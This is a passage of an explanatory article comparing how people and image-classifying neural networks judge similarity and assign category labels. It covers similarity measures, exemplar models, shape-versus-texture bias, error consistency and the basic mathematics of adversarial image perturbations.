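Pearson's correlation, which uses the values instead of their ranks, is about 0.9998 between the two columns, and linear CKA is about 0.9999. But if both systems name vessels by their handles, A's label changes from mug to cup and B's from cup to mug, so half the labels differ. If both name them by width, every label stays the same. The distances are the same in either case, so any score calculated from them is the same whether the exchange changes half the labels or none.

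The score stays high because a squared distance adds up the squared differences on every feature, and width accounts for 100 of the 101 units of variance in this example. The distances therefore depend almost entirely on width, which a readout can ignore when it assigns labels.

Spearman's correlation is very different, at 0.5. (The short formula used earlier applies only when no two distances are equal, so this figure comes from correlating the ranks directly.) Ranks reveal the exchange because ranking gives the same weight to the step from 400 to 404 as to the step from 4 to 400.

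Spearman's correlation isn't necessarily safer. Without squaring, the two larger distances are 20 and 20.1, and noise in a brain scan or human ratings could easily reverse their order. If both systems named vessels by width, their labels would agree perfectly despite the alarming score of 0.5. A researcher has to decide which differences in distance matter before choosing a measure, and that depends on what the readout uses.

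An encoding model might detect the exchange, because no weighted sum of the original width and handle values predicts the new handle values at all. But an electrode may pick up a mixture of features. If it recorded the sum of width and handle in the altered system, its responses to the four vessels would be 9, 11, −9 and −11, and the original width alone would explain 99% of their variance.

These numbers are invented to make a logical point and aren't evidence that real classifiers rely on features that contribute so little to the distances. To find out whether a network does, researchers have to change particular features, such as an object's shape or texture, and see what happens to the label.

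### The same person, with different weights for different tasks

People can also sort the same objects in different ways without any lasting change in how they see them. Robert Nosofsky measured this with a model of categorisation now usually called the generalised context model. In this model, people remember individual examples of each category and classify a new object by its similarity to those examples. That similarity depends on how much attention they give each feature.

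For Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, students at Indiana University viewed 16 semicircles on a screen. The shapes came in four sizes, from 4.51 to 5.36 millimetres, and each contained a line at one of four angles, from 50 to 62 degrees. The distance between shapes *i* and *j* is

*d(i, j)* = √(*w* × (difference in angle)² + (1 − *w*) × (difference in size)²)

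where *w* is the attention weight on angle, between 0 and 1. The differences are psychological ones, which Nosofsky estimated from people's mistakes, and not differences in degrees or millimetres. Similarity falls off with distance:

*s(i, j)* = exp(−*c* × *d(i, j)*²)

A larger *c* means that people distinguish the shapes more sharply. The model's general form allows exponents other than 2. Nosofsky first compared the four combinations of 1 and 2, and using 2 in both formulas fitted the students' mistakes best, though an exponent of 1.8 in the similarity formula then did slightly better. The probability of putting shape *i* in category 1 is then

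P(1 | *i*) = *b* *S*₁ / (*b* *S*₁ + (1 − *b*) *S*₂)

where *S*₁ is the shape's total similarity to the learned examples of category 1, *S*₂ is its total similarity to those of category 2, and *b* is any general preference for answering "1".

One group of students identified each shape by size and angle after seeing it for 150 milliseconds. Shapes they often confused must have looked alike, so Nosofsky used the confusions to place all 16 on a two-dimensional map. Four other groups each learned a different way of dividing the shapes into two categories, then classified some they had not seen in training. Nosofsky predicted their answers by keeping the map fixed and adjusting only *w*, *c* and *b* for each group.

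| Rule that the group learned | Fitted weight on angle | Variance explained | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or large | 0.10 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| Low or high angle | 0.98 | 99.6% | 86.4% |
| Small with high angle or large with low angle, against the rest | 0.80 | 95.2% | 83.1% |
| Either side of a diagonal through the grid of shapes | 0.81 | 98.4% | 85.0% |

One shape illustrates the effect of the weights. It was the largest size and had a line at 54 degrees, and the group that learned to sort by angle had not seen it in training. A category 2 example was the same size and had a line at 58 degrees. A category 1 example had the same 54-degree line but was two sizes smaller.

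With equal weights, the new shape on Nosofsky's map has a similarity of 0.56 to the category 2 example and only 0.004 to the category 1 example. With the fitted weights, the similarities become 0.37 and 0.82. Taking all the learned examples into account, the predicted probability of choosing category 1 rises from 18% to 56%. The students chose it 57% of the time.

The model predicts the labels well, but it needs a new set of weights for each task. Nosofsky estimated those weights from the same answers the model was used to explain. The analysis also left out many students who learned the categories poorly, keeping only 41 of the 83 in the angle group, so the results describe people who had largely worked out what to attend to. Nosofsky left open whether attention changes how similar the shapes look or only how people judge them.

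Nosofsky and Johansen later defended the approach by describing similarity as dependent on context. If they are right, no single table of human similarities will predict how people label things in every task. The linear transformation that Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues fitted to the odd-one-out answers is similar to Nosofsky's weights but more flexible. It captures the weighting people use to pick the odd one out, but they may use a different weighting to name a single picture.

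### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". One of his examples is luggage at an airport. A spectator may compare the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Saying that two things belong together because they are similar therefore explains little until someone specifies the respects in which they are similar, and most of the explanation then comes from those respects.

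If every set of things counts as a property, we can't measure similarity by counting shared properties, because every pair shares the same number. For example, four vessels form 16 possible sets, including the empty one, and each pair appears together in four. Some properties have to count for more than others for one pair to be more similar than another.

Goodman also argued that similarities between pairs of things don't determine what properties the things have. He imagined three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one red and yellow. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Suppose a second set has one disc that is red and blue, one red and yellow, and one red and green. Each pair again shares exactly one colour, so a table of how many colours each pair shares would be the same for both sets. But "has some red on it" applies to all three discs in the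 second set and to only two of Goodman's. A category can therefore depend on a fact about a whole group that can't be found by comparing pairs.

Quine (1969) agreed that a general notion of similarity has doubtful scientific standing, but thought that people could hardly do without one. They expect the next emerald to be green because green emeralds seem alike, even though countless contrived predicates also fit every emerald seen so far. Similarity may be a poor final explanation of a category and still help people extend it to new cases.

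Goodman's objection is strongest against anyone who treats similarity as a fact that needs no explanation. Nosofsky's model largely meets it by specifying the features, the weights and the rule for combining them. RSA also depends on these choices, though less visibly. A plain distance between two patterns of network activity gives a difference of a given size the same weight in every unit, and nothing about the pictures requires this. A researcher who reports that a network and a person "agree about similarity" has already chosen which respects count in the comparison.

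### When similarity and category judgments part

People sometimes place an object in one category while judging it more similar to another. The psychologist Lance Rips described several such cases in *Similarity, Typicality, and Categorization* (1989). In the best-known case, people imagined a round object three inches across, halfway between a quarter (an American coin about an inch wide) and a five-inch pizza. They tended to judge the object more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza.

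Both answers make sense because quarters are all the same size, while pizzas vary. Suppose, for illustration, that pizzas average 12 inches across with a standard deviation of 4, and that quarters have a standard deviation of a hundredth of an inch. The object's diameter differs from the average pizza's by 9 inches and from a quarter's by only 2. But that puts it just over 2 standard deviations from the average pizza and about 200 from a quarter. A decision about which category an object belongs to should take into account how much each category's members vary, and the distance to the category's average leaves this out.

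In another of Rips's cases, people read about an imaginary creature that began life much like a bird. An accident with hazardous chemicals then made it look like an insect, but its offspring were normal. People rated it as more similar to an insect than to a bird, but more likely to be a bird. They seem to have decided what it was using what they knew about its origin, which its appearance no longer showed.

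Edward Smith and Steven Sloman (1994) suggested that people's judgements of similarity and category diverge in this way only under special conditions. Rips had asked people to think aloud, which might have encouraged them to look for a rule. His descriptions also included few of the characteristic features that usually make an object recognisable. *The Differential Effects of Causes on Categorization and Similarity* tested this with richer descriptions and without asking people to think aloud. Knowledge of how a category's attributes cause one another still affected categorisation much more than similarity ratings.

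A defender of similarity can reply that Rips's participants weighted features differently for the two questions, giving the most weight to width when they rated likeness and more weight to the possibility of variation when they chose a category. This is a fair defense of models like Nosofsky's, but it means that similarity ratings alone don't predict the labels. The reply is also harder to extend to the creature, because the creature's origin would have to count as another weighted feature, and "similarity" would then cover nearly everything a person knows about an object.

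### Boundaries that vision does not supply

Monkeys are a useful comparison because their visual systems closely resemble ours, but they don't have our words or customs. Wang's (2026) *eLife* commentary, *Visual Categorization*, discusses a study that tested macaques on many rules for dividing pictures into two groups. The monkeys learned each rule on touchscreens, and the researchers then examined how the animals sorted new pictures.

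The monkeys generalised many of the rules, including the one separating animate from inanimate things, but failed on rules that depend on human culture. They behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people.

The result fits the recordings described earlier, in which IT separates animate from inanimate things in both monkeys and people. A learner can apply that distinction to new pictures by using features already prominent in the visual system. The members of a cultural category can belong together because of what people do with them, and may share no such features. A learner that sees only pictures then has to find some visual regularity in the examples, and that regularity may not hold for the next picture.

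A failure to generalise is weaker evidence than a success, since an animal might do better with more examples or a different reward. But the same method produced good generalisation on many other rules, so the contrast between the two kinds of rule is hard to explain by a general lack of ability or interest. A network that closely matched monkey vision, or even monkey behaviour, might therefore still not use the same categories as people.

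Colour is a simpler case because its visual encoding is well understood. *The origin of color categories* (Bownds, 2025) presents research by Garside and colleagues on whether macaques divide colours into the same categories as one another. They found no consensus among the macaques, although macaques encode colour in the same way as people, who largely agree on colour categories. One monkey had a private colour category. The shared encoding evidently allows categories to form without determining where their boundaries fall. Garside and colleagues suggest that people need something more, such as language, to arrive at common categories.

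Language may not be the only source of shared category boundaries. In *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026) explored the idea that colour categories come from colours that matter to behaviour. They report that macaques acquired colour categories after long experience with a set of coloured objects. This was a conference poster, so it deserves less confidence than a full paper. If the result holds up, animals that use the same objects for the same purposes might come to share boundaries without words for them.

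### Could the geometry be enough after all?

The opposite view has a long history in philosophy. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a region in a space of brain activity, and that its meaning depends on its position relative to other concepts. Two people would share the concept "dog" if it occupied corresponding places in their spaces, with wolves nearby and buses far away.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) and later papers that one cannot compare positions in two spaces without knowing which axes correspond. Saying that an axis stands for the same property in both brains already assumes an account of what it is to represent the same thing, which Churchland had set out to provide. The difficulty seems worse for networks with different numbers of units, because their axes cannot be paired one to one.

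Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered part of this objection in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They trained small networks to classify colours, using different input codes and different numbers of middle-layer units. They compared the distances between colours in one network with those in another, much as RSA does. These distances often correlated strongly even though the networks had quite different axes. Churchland had already used an early version of the work in 1998 to argue that two systems can have similar concepts without sharing any axes.

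To compare the networks, Laakso and Cottrell still needed to know which points to pair, and they knew this because they had shown every network the same colours. Fodor and Lepore could reply that this pairing depends on which colour caused which activity, a fact about the world that the geometry alone did not supply.

Unsupervised matching tries to do without this help. A program receives two tables of distances with all the names removed and looks for the pairing of items that makes the tables agree best. The result is then checked against the hidden names. The program can try every pairing when there are only a few items, but 92 pictures have about 10¹⁴² possible pairings, so it has to search by gradual improvement.

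The vessels show how matching by distance can fail. Their points form a rectangle, which looks the same after a left-right flip, a top-bottom flip or half a turn. Four of the 24 possible pairings therefore match the distances perfectly, but three of those four pair every vessel with the wrong one. An evenly spaced circle of colours would have the same problem, because turning it by one step moves every colour into its neighbour's place without changing the distances.

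Irregular arrangements are easier to match, though noise can still lead to wrong matches. In the invented example used earlier to explain RSA, a brain and a network represent a retriever, a wolf, a bus and a truck. Without the names, two pairings tie for the best rank correlation, 0.89: the correct one and one that swaps the bus and the truck. A pairing that matches both animals to vehicles and both vehicles to animals still reaches 0.83. With more items, each item has more distances that can help distinguish it, if the two systems agree closely enough.

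In their review of representational alignment, Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a method by Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) that finds corresponding concepts in two systems without being given any of the pairs in advance. They also cite Roads and Love (2020), whose work indicates that natural environments support such matching for everyday concepts. Later research they cite suggests that children's early concepts exploit the same regularities. If these findings hold, Churchland was right that relations between concepts can reveal a surprising amount about which concept is which.

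This limits the argument from the four vessels, because their perfect symmetry is unusual. But it shows only which item in one system corresponds to which item in the other, not where either system draws a boundary. Even after a program has correctly matched every vessel, one system can still use width to decide what counts as a mug while the other uses the handle.

Two systems that agree on the distances between images would also sort them into the same groups if both used the same rule to set boundaries from those distances. For example, if each always divided the images at the widest gap, both would divide the vessels by width. Some categories probably follow such gaps, which would help explain why the monkeys readily generalised the division between animate and inanimate things, but other categories cut across them. The labels in a network's training set can also lead its readout to place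 a boundary where there is no large gap, such as between two breeds of dog.

The disagreement depends partly on what "having the same concept" means. Similar geometry is strong evidence that two systems have the same concept if that only requires the concept to have the same pattern of relations to other concepts in both. If the systems must also apply the word to the same things, researchers have to test the labels as well.

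### Same labels, different similarities

Agreement on labels doesn't imply agreement on similarity either. A third system could represent the vessels with widths of ±1 and handles of ±10, so that handles dominate its distances. If it labels vessels by width, it gives all four the same labels as the original system that labels by width. But in its representation A is closest to C, the narrow vessel with the same handle, whereas in the original system's representation A is closest to B.

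The squared distances in these two systems have a Pearson correlation of −0.48, although the systems agree on every label. Their Spearman correlation is 0.5, the same as when the handles of A and B were exchanged. In that example, half the labels changed if both systems labeled by handle. Two systems with a Spearman correlation of 0.5 can therefore agree on all the labels or on only half of them.

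In the comparisons of real networks described earlier, accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted agreement with human similarity judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work by Roads and Love (2021) in which networks that were better at recognising objects often agreed less with human judgments. A network can label images more accurately by separating its training categories more cleanly, even if this makes the distances between those categories less like the ones people perceive.

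More human-like similarities don't steadily improve a network's labels either. The same review describes a finding by Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) that networks learned new categories well from a few labelled examples when their representations agreed either closely or very poorly with people's, and less well when agreement was in between. Representations unlike people's can evidently still suit a particular set of labels, so learning well from few examples is not a reliable sign of human-like representation.

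Even agreement about labels may hold only for the pictures tested. Wang gives the example of a learner that sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. It might infer that the rule is "bird or fish", or that it is "flies or swims", and both rules fit the examples. The first rule puts a penguin with the flamingo, and the second puts it with the tuna. Two systems that use different rules can therefore agree on thousands of photographs of flamingos and tuna and still label a penguin differently.

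## Which features of an image decide its label for people and for networks?

In an ordinary photograph, the features that might identify an object appear together. A cat's outline appears with its fur, and often with a sofa underneath. To find out which feature decides the label, researchers make images that combine features of different objects, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. But the label also depends on which names were available, and people and networks rarely start with the same list.

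### The names on the list

ImageNet's 1,000 categories cover the world unevenly. Around 120 are dog breeds, but none is for giraffes, so a network trained on them has to give a giraffe some other label. Some categories overlap, such as "laptop" and "notebook" computers. Each photograph also has only one official label, however many things it shows. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) estimated that about a fifth of the photographs contain objects from more than one category. If a photograph of a desk shows both a monitor and a mouse but its official label is "monitor", the answer "mouse" counts as an error.

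Most people couldn't use ImageNet's list of labels, since few can tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier and both are on it. Researchers therefore usually ask people to choose from a few everyday categories and convert the network's answer into those categories. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), people chose among 16 categories. For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category. The conversion rule can change the answer. If a network gives five breeds of dog 12% each and "tabby cat" 30%, taking the top label gives "cat", but adding up the probabilities gives "dog", with 60%.

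People also disagree among themselves. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) measured this disagreement in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, using the 10,000 test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories such as "deer", "horse" and "truck". They collected about 51 answers for each picture and published the full distribution as CIFAR-10H. Nearly everyone agrees about many of the pictures, but answers to others vary.

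Ordinary training labels leave out people's doubts about an image, so a network trained on them can't be expected to reproduce those doubts. Suppose 60% of people call a blurry animal a deer and 40% call it a horse. Two people picked at random then agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the official label is "deer", a network that answers "horse" is marked wrong, although 40% of people would give the same answer. When Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the proportions of human answers instead of single labels, the networks did better on pictures from other collections.

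### Shape against texture

To test why a network would call a cat an elephant, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture, or fine surface pattern, of another (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves*, 2018). They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane outline filled with clock faces. The researchers used only objects and textures that all four of their networks could label correctly when shown separately, so the networks had learned both of the competing categories.

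The usual measure, called shape bias, ignores answers that match neither object:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A network that named the shape in 20 pictures, the texture in 40 and something else in the other 40 would have a shape bias of 33% (20 out of 60). The measure counts only the pictures in which the network named the shape or the texture, so it does not show how often the network names the shape overall.

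| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| AlexNet (2012) | 43% |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 31% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 22% |
| VGG-16 (2014) | 17% |

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that texture might be enough to recognise the objects in ImageNet. If so, ordinary training would do little to make a network learn features for overall shape. They tested this by repainting the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, with no change to the network's design.

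Later networks became more like people without being trained on special pictures. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported a shape bias of 87% for a very large vision transformer. In the same year, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*) reported a shape bias of 99%, slightly higher than people's, for Imagen, a program that generates pictures from text. To classify a picture with Imagen, they added noise to it and found which category name, given as a caption, best helped the program remove the noise.

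*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks that came close to the human level of shape bias, even though the largest training set had only 1.5 million pictures. The pictures imitated the development of human sight, starting with the blurred, low-contrast, nearly colourless vision of a newborn and gradually becoming sharper. Perhaps blur removes fine texture early in training, so the network has to start with larger features.

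### What the conflict test measures

A high shape bias can be easier to get than it seems. In the original pictures, the texture often fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more of the picture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background raised shape bias consistently and substantially across 86 networks. For ordinary networks, this raised the score about as much as training on repainted photographs had. An analysis of which parts of the picture influenced a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs found that small patches rich in texture still drove its decisions, so its score of 81% doesn't show that it had learned to use the whole outline.

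The 2025 study with 16 categories instead weakened one feature at a time. The researchers suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and suppressed overall shape by cutting each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces. Among the networks tested, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on the original pictures when texture was suppressed and 83% when overall shape was suppressed. If it had depended mainly on texture, smoothing should have reduced its accuracy far more than shuffling. The researchers concluded that such networks rely mostly on local shape, such as the curve of an ear, which survives inside one piece of the grid.

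These findings can both be right, because a network that always follows texture when it conflicts with shape may still recognise objects well by shape when texture is unavailable. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) likewise distinguishes which feature dominates in a conflict from how much ordinary recognition depends on each. It also cites earlier evidence that a network's intermediate layers can encode shape even when the final label follows texture. In that case, networks differ from people at least partly in how they use the encoded features to assign a label.

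Networks that classify images by texture don't necessarily represent textures as people do. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, used 5,640 pictures of surfaces that people had sorted under 47 descriptions, such as "striped", "woven" and "bumpy". For each picture, they recorded which features in a network layer tended to be active together, regardless of where in the picture they occurred. A program then divided the pictures into 47 groups by the similarity of these records. Knowing a picture's group supplied at most about 2.7 of the roughly 5.5 bits of information (log₂ 47) needed to identify which of the 47 equally common descriptions people had given it.

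The networks with higher Brain-Score results were no better at this. The correlation with the average score was −0.13, although a sample of 12 networks could reveal only a strong relationship. Brain-Score focuses on object recognition, and a network can evidently do well on it without grouping surfaces as people do.

### The right parts in the wrong places

Shape includes both local features, such as the curve of a bear's back or the outline of its paw, and the arrangement of those features. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) separated the two by altering animal silhouettes so that the local features remained but were in the wrong arrangement. Elder calls these altered silhouettes "Frankensteins" in an account by York University.

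Rearranging the parts of the silhouettes confused people but made little difference to the networks. The networks' answers were more accurate than people's, but this is evidence against them as models of human vision, because a system that recognises a bear just as easily with its parts in the wrong places can't be relying much on where the parts belong. Baker and Elder also tested networks modified with the aim of making them more like the brain, and these didn't become sensitive to the arrangement either.

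Newer networks do better on a harder version of this test. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* used pairs of pictures made from the same pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it labels both pictures correctly, which it can't do by counting pieces. Scores varied widely among the 86 networks. The best were vision transformers trained without category labels, such as DINOv2, or trained to match pictures with text. So networks seem able to learn sensitivity to arrangement, though training them to name ImageNet categories often doesn't produce it.

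Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, used a related method to test people, with pictures that look like one thing upright and another when turned. Turning a picture can change an animal into an inanimate object while nearly all its simple visual features stay the same. In eight experiments, whether people saw something animate affected what they held in memory and where they directed their attention. This suggests that people's interpretation of the whole picture matters well before anyone asks them to label it.

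### Silhouettes and small crosses

A study published in the journal *iScience* in September 2026 is the broadest recent test of these differences. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks, which varied in design and training. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, including cats, butterflies, cars and ears of corn. The dpa news agency's report, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, describes the main conditions:

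- solid black silhouettes, with no internal detail
- patches of texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline
- many small copies of an object packed together to fill the picture, which keeps the internal details but destroys the usual outline.

No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. Whenever recognition depended on the overall outline alone, the networks did worse than people. This result covers a much wider range of networks than the four that Geirhos and colleagues tested, so a few old designs can't explain it.

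In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. According to Deutschlandfunk (2026), people could still easily name the object from its contour, but most of the networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies "crossword puzzle", "window screen" or "chain mail". The news agency dpa also reports the label "nematode", a kind of worm.

All four of these labels are on the ImageNet list. "Chain mail" is a fair description of a surface covered in small crosses, and a network that has to give a picture one name cannot answer "a cat-shaped piece of chain mail". The people had a reason to ignore the crosses, because they could tell that somebody had drawn an animal and filled it in. The cross-filled pictures therefore partly test whether a system treats the shape or the pattern as the subject. The plain silhouettes are stronger evidence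 that the networks are weak at recognising shape, because they contain no competing pattern and the networks still did worse than people.

Networks trained on pictures together with text had success rates much closer to people's overall. But they too lost their advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or presented it by itself, according to dpa. A researcher quoted in ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026) concluded that current models do not fully resemble people, even though they learned from enormous numbers of photographs people took. These results seem at odds with the near-human shape bias of some recent networks. The likely explanation is that when shape and texture suggest different labels, a network can choose the shape's label using local pieces of outline, while a silhouette offers little besides the outline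 as a whole.

### Do people and networks miss the same pictures?

Two observers can be equally accurate and never make the same mistake. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced for comparing people with networks in *Beyond accuracy*, measures how far their mistakes coincide. It uses Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Qian and colleagues criticised. If the observers' accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on a proportion of pictures equal to

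*c*(expected) = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

The score compares this with the proportion observed:

*κ* = (*c*(observed) − *c*(expected)) / (1 − *c*(expected))

Suppose a person labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly and a network labels 80 correctly. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If 7 of the pictures they miss are the same, the person alone misses 3, the network alone misses 13, and both get the other 77 right. The observed agreement is then 0.84, and *κ* = 0.10/0.26, or about 0.38. If they shared only 2 misses, with the same accuracies as before, the observed agreement would be 0.74 and *κ* would be zero.

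The measure depends only on whether each answer is right. If a person calls a blurry cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, both answers are wrong, so they count as agreement. The measure can therefore make a network seem more human-like than its labels are.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks of different designs made remarkably consistent errors with one another, but their errors matched people's only a little more than chance would predict. CORnet-S, which was built to resemble the ventral stream and had one of the best Brain-Score results at the time, behaved much like an ordinary ResNet-50. This was an early sign that a network could be good at predicting neural recordings yet no better than other networks at predicting which images people would misclassify.

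A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They found that networks trained on much bigger collections were nearly as accurate as people on distorted pictures, and in some cases more accurate. The networks' errors had also become more human-like. CLIP, a network trained on images and text, had the highest error consistency with people, at about 0.28. A substantial gap remained, and most networks still resembled one another more than they resembled people.

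Small differences in these scores mean little. In the example with 100 pictures, a rough 95% confidence interval around 0.38 runs from about 0.1 to almost 0.7. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that researchers had been reporting the scores without confidence intervals, and provided a method for calculating them. Part of the improvement since 2020 may also come from accuracy alone, as Qian and colleagues objected.

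### Pictures designed to make networks disagree

Ordinary test pictures are a poor way to choose between networks that nearly always give the same answers. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) therefore synthesised pictures on which networks disagree and asked people what they saw. They worked with handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

For networks A and B, the program looks for a picture in which A finds a 3 and no 7, while B finds a 7 and no 3. It gives each candidate picture *x* a score:

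min{ *p*A(3 | *x*), 1 − *p*A(7 | *x*), *p*B(7 | *x*), 1 − *p*B(3 | *x*) }

Each *p* is the probability that a network assigns to a digit being present. These probabilities don't have to sum to 1, so a network can give every digit a low one. If A gives 0.9 to the 3 and 0.1 to the 7, and B gives 0.8 to the 7 and 0.3 to the 3, the score is 0.7, the smallest of 0.9, 1 − 0.1, 0.8 and 1 − 0.3. A picture therefore scores well only if both networks classify it confidently and they disagree. The program starts with random pixels and changes them step by step to raise the score.

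Suppose network A labels a picture a 3 and network B labels it a different digit. If people see a 3, this counts against B, and if they see a scribble, it counts against both networks. Calling a network's label an error requires researchers to decide the right answer in advance, but this method doesn't. People rated how likely each category was to be present, and the researchers measured how well each network predicted those ratings.

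The networks that best predicted people's answers had learned what pictures in each category look like, as well as how to tell the categories apart. For digits, the best network contained a separate model of each digit. Each model produced its closest match to the picture, and the network chose the digit whose match was best. For photographs, the best network was trained both to classify pictures and to estimate how plausible they were. None of the networks fully accounted for people's answers. The pictures were tiny and the categories few, so the result might not apply to ordinary photographs. But Imagen, which also learned to produce pictures, was later found to have an unusually human-like tendency to label pictures by shape. This makes it more credible that learning what pictures look like leads networks to label them more as people do.

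### How much can training change?

Training accounts for much of the texture bias, because the same network follows shape more often after learning from different pictures. But Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that the root cause is the design of convolutional networks that pass activity in one direction, and that neither more data nor more varied pictures will fix the bias. He thinks networks need new designs that can combine information from across the picture.

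If shape bias is the measure, the gains from repainted photographs and from imitating a baby's sight count against the strong form of this claim. They are weaker evidence if the measure is whether the network uses the whole shape, because the patch analysis found that repainted photographs can raise the shape-bias score without making the network use the whole shape much more. Kayyam's argument also covers only one family of networks, which does not include the vision transformers that did best on the anagrams. Those transformers can combine distant parts of a picture from their first layer onwards.

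Experiments suggest that a very large amount of training can give networks some of the human ability to recognise objects from broken outlines. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) describes a test in which 50 people named objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels, using only fragments of their outlines. Some pictures used dots and others used short line segments that followed the contour. People did well even with few fragments, and better with segments than with dots. The researchers ran the same test on more than 1,000 networks (1,038, according to Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, 2026). Most networks barely beat chance. Only those trained on about five billion pictures began to approach human performance, and these also tended to do better with segments.

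A child learns to recognise line drawings without seeing anything close to five billion photographs, so even a network that matches people at this has probably learned it differently. Baker and Elder suspect that classifying images is too narrow a task. People use vision to pick things up, avoid obstacles and judge what is behind what. An object's overall layout matters for all of these, but naming the object in a photograph may need only a few distinctive details.

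Shading and internal contours can reveal an object's three-dimensional shape, which helps when its outline is unfamiliar. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used 120,000 pictures of computer-modelled objects, with substituted textures and seen from many angles, to study these cues in people and networks. How much the cues helped people depended on whether they saw the object from a usual or an unusual angle. The researchers reasoned that a network that gained equally from both kinds of view would not be forming a solid model of the object, which people seem to do. The cues affected ResNet-50 and two transformers differently from people.

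*Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (Jagadeesh and Gardner, 2022) compared brain responses to natural pictures of objects with responses to scrambled versions that had similar features in the wrong places. People notice such scrambling at once, but activity in the category-selective areas of human visual cortex didn't distinguish natural pictures from scrambled ones, although it did distinguish between categories. Networks trained on ImageNet also failed to distinguish natural pictures from scrambled ones. If this is right, the networks may resemble these areas fairly well, and people's sensitivity to arrangement must depend on something else, perhaps other brain areas or a different way of reading out the same activity.

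## How can an image look unchanged to a person and change its label for a network?

Szegedy and colleagues did not find their "ostriches" by adding random specks to photographs. They set up a search. Given an image *x* and a label *l* that they wanted the network to assign, they looked for the smallest change *r* that would produce this label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. An exact answer is too hard to compute for a deep network, so they minimised

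*c* × |*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*)

The loss is small when the network gives label *l* a high probability, and *c* sets how heavily larger changes to the image are penalized. A program calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the loss, adjusts all the pixels accordingly, and repeats.

The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On small images of handwritten digits, an adversarial change of typically 0.06 per pixel reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable to people, yet about half of them still got the right label. Szegedy and colleagues therefore suggested that the misclassified images lie in small pockets that random sampling almost never hits.

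Many of the altered images also caused errors in networks with a different design or different training images. The error rate ranged from 2% to 87% across pairs of digit classifiers, but it was often too high for the errors to be accidents of one network's training.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Take a classifier that computes a score directly from the pixels as a weighted sum, *w* · *x*. A change *η* to the image adds *w* · *η* to the score. If each input value may change by at most *ε*, the score rises most when the change is +*ε* wherever the weight is positive and −*ε* wherever it is negative. With *n* inputs and weights that all have the same size *m*, every input then contributes *εm*, and the total is

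*ε* × *m* × *n*

A random change adds or subtracts *ε* at each input with equal probability. Most of the contributions cancel, so the typical total is *ε* × *m* × √*n*. The aligned change therefore moves the score √*n* times as far. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs, so the factor is about 388, even though both changes alter each input by the same amount.

Suppose each weight has size 0.01 and each input value changes by 0.007. The aligned change moves the score by 10.5, while a typical random change moves it by 0.03. In the toy network described earlier, "golden retriever" led "lion" by 0.5. If these weights gave the difference between the two scores, an aligned change of one brightness step to about one in twelve input values would erase that lead.

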